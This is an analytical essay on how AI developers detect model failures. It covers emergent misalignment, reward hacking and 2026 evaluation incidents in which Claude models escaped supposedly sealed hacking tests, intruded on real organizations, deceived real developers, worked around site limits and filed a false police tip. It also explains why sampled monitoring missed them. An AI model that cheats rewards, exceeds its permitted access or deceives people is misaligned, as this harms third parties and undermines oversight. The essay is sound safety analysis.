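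The post's most informative admission is that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. The warnings had covered the first two steps, and the reviewers failed at the third. The opposite happened with GPT-4o, where people sensed a problem but automated measures outweighed their concerns. Replacing human judgment with automated checks, or the reverse, would therefore have fixed only one of these failures.

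Anthropic doesn't publish how many warnings reviewers dismissed, or how many of the dismissals were correct. A reviewer who sees many false alarms can easily learn to dismiss correct warnings too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 80 of the flawed ones and 180 of the sound ones. A reviewer who dismissed all 260 warnings would be right 69% of the time and would leave 80 flawed environments in use. If she rarely learned how the environments she cleared turned out, she would have little reason to change. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. This will give reviewers more work unless the monitors also become more accurate, which the company says it is working on.

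An experiment in the same post suggests how much wrongly dismissing a warning can matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated computer systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment exaggerates the danger of dismissing any one warning, because it trained the model on 80 flawed environments at once rather than leaving a few in a large mixture.

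### A result that experts did not predict

Anthropic's experiment builds on a discovery that surprised most researchers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, including Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit Truthful AI, reported that a small amount of training on a narrow task could make a model behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes that it did not disclose. When asked about unrelated topics, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, deceived people or praised Nazis.

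In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says the misalignment disappeared when the researchers removed the security holes from the training data. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the data asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned something from the deception as well as from the code. Weaker models showed much less of the effect with this dataset, perhaps because they did not understand what was wrong with the behavior.

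Evans knows of no theory that predicted the result. He and his colleagues described the experiment to people without revealing the outcome, and those people did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict it in a pre-registered survey. The two accounts may describe the same survey, so they should probably count as one piece of evidence. This is still better evidence of surprise than most, because the people surveyed did not yet know the result.

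This surprise was very different from the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test in April 2025, since its own specification discouraged the behavior. But before Betley and colleagues' work, nobody had a reason to test a model trained to write code by asking which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party. One trained model answered that question with a group of leading Nazis. A framework based on foreseeable paths to harm would have left this one out, however diligent its writers were.

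Once an open-ended question had led to the discovery of the effect, developers could test for it formally. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced it in models that write out their reasoning, and some of those models stated bad intentions in that reasoning. Anthropic used a setup close to its normal training for coding, with some tasks that allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviors unrelated to code.

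Evans also describes how some of Anthropic's "helpful-only" models were somewhat misaligned, which Anthropic had not intended and the people using them had not realized. Developers train these models to answer harmful requests so that they can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Evaluators who use them to measure dangerous abilities have little reason to examine the models' attitudes. The failure to notice the misalignment could be displacement, but it could equally be a coverage gap.

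The unexpected discovery of emergent misalignment is a single case, so it is weak evidence that researchers without a required list of tests notice more. Many people outside the companies had also trained and questioned language models for years without finding it. The discovery does show that careful people had been unable to list an important fault in advance.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the first step that clearly failed in each case. Where staff and users noticed at different times, it gives both.

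| Case | Who noticed | Route | How long it took | Step that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | Some expert testers, then users | Hands-on testing; feedback after release | Testers before launch; clear to OpenAI two days after the rollout finished | Acted on |
| Degraded Claude responses, 2025 | Users | Public complaints and feedback | About a month from the first fault to its fix | Recognized: complaints did not point to one cause |
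| Claude Code forgetting its reasoning, 2026 | Users | Feedback and public examples | 15 days from release to fix | Recorded: most internal sessions did not show the bug |
| Claude Code length limit, 2026 | Anthropic staff | Broader evaluations during an inquiry into complaints | 4 days | Recorded: the evaluations run before release did not show the drop |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | Users and a safety researcher | Complaints; a request to widen a check | About four months from the first check to the cause | Acted on |
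| Notes to "the reviewer", 2026 | Anthropic | Observation during training | Within three days of training | None |
| Flawed training environments, 2026 | Automated monitors | Warnings sent to human reviewers | Not given | Recognized: reviewers dismissed some correct warnings |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Researchers outside the large developers | Questions unrelated to the training task | Not given | None |

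Users appear often in the table partly because of how cases become public. A company has more reason to disclose a fault that its customers are already discussing than one that staff caught in time. Anthropic described its February rollback six months later, in a post prompted by other incidents. Suppose a developer's models have 100 anomalies in a year, of which staff find 70 before release, users find 20 and nobody finds the other 10. If the company publishes 15 of the cases found by users and 2 of those found by staff, users will appear to have made 88% of the discoveries, although staff made 78% of all discoveries that year.

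Any such record omits the 10 that nobody found, which matter most for judging whether formal process makes developers less attentive. Hindsight can also make a tester's vague doubt look more perceptive in a postmortem than it did in the meeting. Doubts about updates that turned out well rarely get a postmortem.

Regular disclosure would reduce some of this selection. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The reports would be more useful alongside a count of every anomaly staff logged in the same period, including those they investigated and decided were harmless.

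## Incidents during tests in 2026 that went unnoticed

Users found several of the faults in those postmortems because the faults disrupted their work, but a test has no users to report a model's misbehavior. In 2026, AI models took harmful actions on the real internet while developers and outside evaluators were testing them, and in some cases nobody noticed for months. Later disclosures give enough dates to show when people found out and, in part, why it took so long.

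### The search that found the incidents

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, an outside company, built some of these exercises for Anthropic. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and in a few runs it got into the systems of real organizations.

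Neither company knew this on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's response. On July 23, staff began searching the records of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests for anything similar, and they stopped all such tests that day after seeing signs of internet access. By July 24 they had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. They contacted Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, and Anthropic published its account on July 30.

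The evidence had therefore been in storage for months, and staff found it about a day after they started looking. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. In another incident, Claude published a malicious package on a public software repository, whose automatic defenses removed it within an hour. Anthropic learned of this only from its own records.

The July search covered 141,006 runs and missed a fourth incident. In an assessment published on September 9, Anthropic said that the search had covered the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had relied on an AI agent for the search so that it could disclose quickly despite the volume. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group, found another set of runs with internet access. One of them, from January 2026, contained an intrusion by an early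 version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The tests had gone wrong because people were mistaken about which environments were sealed. This miss repeated that mistake on a smaller scale, because the first search covered only the environments they thought might not be sealed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for simple signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is some evidence that the search works, but four is a small number, and knowledge of those incidents may have shaped the search. A search that missed a third of all such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time. Automated monitors can also misjudge a model's situation in the same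 way the model does, and so fail to flag a problem.

### What had been in place

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. It wrote on August 31 that, for the rest, it had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

Samples are a poor way to find something this rare. The July incidents occurred in 6 of 141,006 runs. If a monitor reviews a random 1% of the runs, the chance that its sample includes at least one of the six is

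1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6%

A 10% sample raises the chance to 47%, and the monitor would still have to recognize the incident. The July search did much better because it checked every run for one specific sign. Anthropic could have run the same search in May if anyone had thought of it.

People had little reason to suspect that a model could reach the internet, because the test environment's configuration was supposed to prevent it. Anthropic says it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defense. It also acknowledges that a test may seem low-risk when all the companies in it are fictional.

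In early April, the
same month as the earliest of the incidents found in July, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Much of the effort dealt with attacks on Anthropic's own systems and the use of Claude inside the company. "What this work missed was evaluations", according to the August 31 post, above all those that outside partners ran.

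In a risk report that April, Anthropic listed among its core findings that its monitoring and alignment assessment had improved since Claude Opus 4.6. They may well have improved, but nobody had yet found the January intrusion by an early version of that model, even though the records were still in storage. Collman and colleagues wanted developers to estimate how much their monitoring still misses, and a finding that monitoring has improved does not provide that estimate.

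### What the tests before release missed

Before each release, Anthropic also audits the model for misaligned behavior. In September, it wrote that these audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. The company's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the two tendencies involved. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and the other was recklessness in pursuit of a task.

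Anthropic had never tested the combination of conditions in which these tendencies became dangerous, which was a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being simulated and real and no intended solution within the permitted area. The runs were also long, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had already acknowledged the difficulty of testing long runs on a network in a short time. It also describes a new 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic had introduced before wider use of a model inside the company. A 34-hour run could not finish within such a review.

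After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. But a few runs would probably have revealed such a frequent fault before release if somebody had built the test, so the failure to catch it looks like a gap in test coverage.

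One training decision fits that explanation less well. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as tasks that reward only accepting failure, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

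The evaluations had picked up a difference, but it was within the normal range of variation, so staff had a reasonable statistical excuse to discount it. A real but modest decline would often fall within that range too. Staff also had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier. They gave clear evidence about usability more weight than faint evidence about safety, much as users' ratings had outweighed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

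### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had said there was no internet access, so Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic's August 31 post still described an operational failure but added two alignment problems. By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward deciding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

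Anthropic based its July explanation on what the model had written about its own situation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis. In the following weeks, staff showed Mythos 5 each piece of output from the transcript of its run in isolation, and it judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of real systems. During the run, it had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. Staff also restarted the model partway through the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real. It became more likely to say they were real, but its actions hardly changed, and it mostly stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

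In its July account, Anthropic had also found some encouragement in the third incident, in which the newest of the three models realized its target was real and stopped. Staff later restarted that model at the same point many times, and it stopped in only about 5% or 6% of attempts. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been luck. People in Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments likewise gave credit for a good outcome that was due to chance. Anthropic did warn in July that three cases were too few for firm conclusions.

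Staff found the right transcripts in a day but needed almost seven weeks to work out what was wrong in them. Finding a transcript is only the second of the five steps. A slower, more structured examination helped with the third, recognition, where the quick reading had partly failed.

Most of this history comes from Anthropic, whose conduct is in question. By September 9, the company had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The interviews could matter more than the transcripts, because a transcript can't show whether somebody at Anthropic or Irregular had seen something strange before July and didn't pursue it.

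### A false tip to the police

On July 18, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up tip. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police had not noticed the tip because the website had marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

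The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. Omitting this way to cause harm on a website left a coverage gap in the instructions rather than in a test.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on websites and in software. It said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the company calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude gets around an obstacle instead of stopping. The tip seems different, since the form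 was open to anyone and Claude had no obstacle to get around.

The tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic reported on its search of 481 million transcripts. The search found no other incident as serious as the four intrusions, and the tip doesn't contradict that. But if the search covered the Haiku run, a system looking for break-ins did not flag a false statement to the police. If it didn't cover that run, the 481 million transcripts left out some of what Claude was doing on the live web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This change makes a similar incident less likely, but it doesn't help anyone notice one sooner.

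### The UK case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had given the models internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do with them. Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

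On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The behavior therefore went unnoticed for at most three days, but this was partly luck. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. An agent that behaved just as badly over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. Someone outside the institute had already become suspicious. The agent's proposed code was publicly challenged while the agent was still running, and a human maintainer of the project refused to accept it.

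Misbehavior was also far more common in this exercise than in Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Someone reading ten of those 43 transcripts at random would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the nine. Monitoring a small sample is a reasonable way to catch behavior this frequent, but it was almost useless for catching Anthropic's six runs in 141,006.

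AISI says it had no monitoring designed for the purpose because it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI had treated the good behavior of earlier models as evidence about a new one, much as NASA relied on past flights. But normalization of deviance is the wrong term for this, because NASA had repeatedly seen and accepted damage, whereas AISI says it had never before observed some of this behavior, such as agents targeting real people with deception.

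The institute has also begun checking old transcripts for similar behavior that nobody had caught. It had scanned around 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Three explanations

| Case | When it happened | When testers noticed | Time unnoticed | What led to the discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | About seven months | Preparing transcripts for METR |
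| Three other Claude models | From April 2026 | July 24 | Three to four months for the earliest | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | Discovery by Anthropic |
| AISI's hacking exercise | July 25–28 | July 28 | Three days at most | A general security alert |

The belief that the tests were sealed clearly mattered in the first two cases, because people who think a test cannot reach the internet have little reason to search its records for internet traffic. But the belief does not seem to have come from a reassuring check, since Anthropic lists careful validation of the connections among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The record also does not mention anyone seeing an odd transcript and dismissing it. A required test of the connection before each exercise might have corrected the belief, so the problem in these cases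 was too little formal process. The belief does not explain the UK case, where the evaluators had opened the connection themselves.

A shortage of hours cannot be the main reason staff had not found three incidents in May or June. Nobody can read 141,006 transcripts, but AI tools could do most of the reading, and staff found the three within a day of starting to search the same volume of records. Volume does help explain why the first search missed the January case, because it led Anthropic to use a quicker method. The wish to publish quickly also seems to have left less time for analysis, which is a form of displacement, though the affected organizations had good reason to want early notice.

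The security campaign and the overhaul of training environments that spring may have taken up the time of people who would otherwise have examined tests. That would be a clearer case of displacement, but the disclosures don't show that those people would have read test transcripts, and before July nobody seems to have thought to look there.

A gap in coverage fits more of these cases than any other explanation. No monitor checked Irregular's exercises for internet access, no pre-release test combined the conditions that brought out the worst behavior, Haiku's instructions did not mention forms, and AISI did not monitor its agents as they worked. The usual result of a capture-the-flag exercise shows whether the model retrieved the hidden data, but not where it looked. In each case, the same people would probably have missed the behavior even with fewer rules to follow.

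The case for a coverage gap is weaker than it looks because it rests partly on the absence of reported doubts. Developers and AISI wrote these accounts, and they might have left out a tester whose doubts led to no action. The testers' unease about GPT-4o is known only because OpenAI chose to mention it. Another reason for caution is that human reviewers dismissed some correct alerts in training environments as false alarms. Reassurance would become a much better explanation if METR's interviews turned up someone who saw one of the April transcripts and assumed it was harmless because the test was sealed.

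### What the stored records made possible

Formal process also contributed to these discoveries. Anthropic had kept transcripts of the runs rather than only scores, including a transcript from January that nobody had any reason to reread. Neither Irregular nor the organizations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusions, so these cases might never have come to light without the transcripts. The stored records also let staff restart the models from exact points in the runs, which allowed them to correct the July explanation.

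Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing for an outside review. Gathering documents for the assessor, which critics of auditing often regard as a distraction, made staff check which runs had actually had internet access. This exposed a mistake in their own search before METR had begun its investigation.

Regular risk reports can have a similar effect. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its February risk rating because of the missing filters on its contractor platforms, not the intrusions during tests. But it could correct that rating only because its process had required it to write one down.

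The same report rated undetected severe misalignment "very unlikely", but a few weeks later the September assessment said that auditing had failed to warn of misalignment this severe. Both statements can be true, because severe misalignment in the report means a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic found no sign of that in the incidents, nor any attempt by the models to evade oversight. Even so, the incidents are evidence about how much auditing misses, and the next risk report will have to take them into account.

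However, having the records did not lead anyone to search them. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed a failure in July, and it found the January run because METR was about to look. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic would have had the same transcripts but might have kept running the same tests with the connection open.

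## Whether staff report what they notice

Someone who recognizes that a model is behaving strangely may still not report it, because she fears blame or doubts that anyone will want to hear it. METR's interviews at Anthropic may turn up such a case, but the best-known evidence comes from hospital nurses.

### Drug errors in eight hospital units

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found that, across eight hospital units, detected drug error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* puts the gap between the best and worst units at more than tenfold.

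Edmondson then brought in a second researcher, who interviewed and observed the staff without knowing her results or her hypotheses. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses told him that mistakes were natural and normal to document. In the two units that hardly ever reported any, nurses said that "heads will roll" and "you get put on trial". Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness may be the larger influence where errors have serious consequences.

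Eight units is a small sample, and a tenfold gap between the two extremes overstates the usual difference. Staff in the better units may also have looked harder for errors, or had patients who needed more drugs. Blinding the second researcher makes it less likely that he heard only what he expected, but it doesn't rule out those explanations.

The study implies that when an AI developer receives few reports, staff may have noticed few anomalies or may have left many unreported. Suppose one evaluation team notices 50 anomalies in a quarter and reports 80% of them, while another notices 100 and reports 10%. Their manager receives 40 reports from the first team and 10 from the second, and may well conclude that the second team's models behave better.

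Independent reviewers could reread the same transcripts to help estimate what share of anomalies staff report. If they find 20 anomalies, of which staff had already reported 5, staff are probably reporting about a quarter of all anomalies in the transcripts. This estimate assumes that both groups tend to find the same kinds of anomaly. It also doesn't separate anomalies nobody noticed from those somebody noticed but didn't report.

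In a 1999 study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson measured psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors and asking for help, and this learning accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance. A team's confidence in its own abilities did not predict learning once she controlled for psychological safety. The direction of cause is less certain, since performing well may make a team feel safer.

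Nurses were reporting their own mistakes, whereas an engineer who reports that a model deleted a file usually is not, unless she built the training exercise that taught the model to do it. She is more likely to worry about holding up a release or raising a false alarm. Fear of blame may therefore matter less at an AI developer than it did in these hospitals, but a count of reports is just as ambiguous.

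People also fail to report things for reasons other than fear. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied everyday failures in front-line hospital work, which staff usually handle with a workaround or a quick fix. A nurse who finds supplies missing borrows some from the next ward and gets on with her shift. An engineer whose test run ends strangely may likewise restart it, get a normal result and forget about the first one, so nobody else learns of the problem.

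### The aviation reporting system

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to a NASA presentation (2021), the United pilots had told their company, but there was no way to share this with other airlines, so the warning never reached the TWA crew.

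The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 as a way to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that seemed unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for most of it, but NASA runs it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA expected its role as enforcer to discourage people from using the system. NASA also pays for the system's director, which NASA says assures independence.

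NASA's analysts remove identifying details from each report before they share it. They send the reporter a stamped strip from the form as proof of filing. The FAA's rules prohibit it from using the reports for enforcement, except reports of accidents or crimes, which the program excludes.

A pilot who files a report also gets limited protection if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, she must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within 10 days. Pilots' groups fought a proposal to change this protection in 1979, and the president of one told Congress that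 removing immunity would mean a return to ignorance.

NASA also sends alerts to whoever can fix a hazard, publishes a newsletter called *CALLBACK*, and keeps a public database. Mechanics can therefore see that somebody reads the reports, which gives them a reason to keep reporting.

It is hard to show that the system has made flying safer, because the whole country got it at once, leaving no comparison group, and airliners were getting alarms that warn of approaching ground at about the same time. The story of Flight 514 suggests how the system could make flying safer, and AOPA's article quotes praise for it as one of the most effective tools for spotting trends before they cause accidents. In 2025 the government asked pilots for their opinions on the system's effectiveness, but these are better evidence that pilots trust the system than that it prevents accidents.

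The reports also don't show how often a problem occurs. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it is not. It adds that automatic monitoring of flight data may change what crews report, because some airlines encourage a written explanation whenever the monitoring raises an alert. The protection probably skews the reports too, because it gives pilots a selfish reason to file within 10 days if they may have broken a rule, but not if they merely saw something puzzling.

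NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to detect safety issues from "sometimes 'weak' signals", and stresses that it is not a whistleblowing system. A person can file a report without accusing anyone. AI developers have no equivalent shared system, although OpenAI's embarrassing public disclosure in July 2026 had a similar effect, prompting Anthropic to search its own records. If developers had routinely shared smaller oddities, Anthropic might have searched earlier.

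### Channels inside AI companies

No known published survey asks staff at the leading developers how often they notice odd model behavior and tell nobody. A short survey could ask whether this had happened in the past three months and, if so, whether the person had been short of time, had assumed the passed tests settled the matter, or had feared the consequences. The answers would help to separate displacement and reassurance from fear as reasons for not reporting. The survey would miss anomalies that nobody recognized, and the most frightened employees might not answer honestly.

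In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because those focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what they had seen, which the confidentiality agreements may partly explain. That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which includes a hotline for anonymous reports. Anthropic also has protections for staff who report possible noncompliance.

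Even where a reporting channel exists, people may expect a report to go well or badly. In the hospitals Edmondson studied, that expectation varied between units. She told Harvard Magazine that psychological safety is "very much a local phenomenon", a feature of groups of about four to 20 people rather than of whole organizations. Under the same policy, a developer could have one team where engineers post every oddity in a shared chat and another where nobody does.

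### The dismissals at OpenAI

News of dismissals can change what people expect. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

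OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. When the news broke on October 1, the company said they had done so "outside established company procedures". A week later it said that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" and that the decisions to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

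Korbak did make that link. He wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he added. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing the relevant policies "in real time". They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

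The other two cases have little to do with METR. The letter says that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable to monitors. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on the readability of OpenAI's newest model.

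The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three had "violated clear policies", while the letter describes rules that were still changing. Dated copies of the policies and the messages to METR would settle much of this, but neither side's public account includes them. Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient.

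The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. If OpenAI had good reasons but kept them private, a colleague still can't tell which conduct to avoid, and the cautious response is to say less to outsiders about anything sensitive. The letter reports that its writers' former colleagues have become afraid to speak. It is weak evidence of how many are afraid, because the writers had already left and had a reason to stress the harm. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing the pace of frontier AI, so many had been willing to take a public position under their own names.

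Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." This more formal process would help staff report what they notice, because written permission protects an employee better than a manager's informal approval.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, under protocols that cover discussions with employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot falls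 short of Altman's promise. The difference matters for reporting because an assessor who can talk freely with staff may hear a doubt that nobody wrote down. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for investigators to be able to interview employees.

### What former employees can tell us

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic on October 3 that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that a company that finds problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch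 reports quits*, 2026).

Robinson knew OpenAI's formal safety process from the inside, and he blames the culture rather than a missing rule. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI developers to run like nuclear plants. Nuclear plants have far more procedure than any AI company, so his criticism does not clearly support the view that process makes staff less attentive. His complaint about the pace of launches is closer to what Vaughan called the culture of production at NASA. If he is right, the schedule is displacing careful work, which may include the safety paperwork itself.

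Testimony like this can establish particular facts, such as what a manager told someone or which warning a team received, especially if documents back it up. But it can't show how common an experience is, because people who leave in protest differ from those who stay. The company also often can't answer in full without discussing private personnel matters. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first to be pushed out under suspicious circumstances. An earlier case is just as hard to judge from outside. In February 2026, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

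The number of public critics is also ambiguous in the way Edmondson's error counts were. Suppose two companies each have 300 safety staff. At the first, 30 have serious concerns and 20% of them speak publicly, which makes six critics. At the second, 150 have serious concerns but only 2% of them speak publicly, which makes three. The second company has half as many public critics even though five times as many of its safety staff are worried. OpenAI has had more public dissent than most of its rivals, and some of that may reflect the openness that Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they valued there.

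### What the law requires

Two laws now give some reports legal status. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| | California | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
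| Incidents that developers must report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
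| Whistleblowers protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of these incidents | Workers, contractors and others who report breaches of the Act |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its deception category comes closest to covering an anomaly, because it doesn't require harm to anyone. But the model must have deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk.

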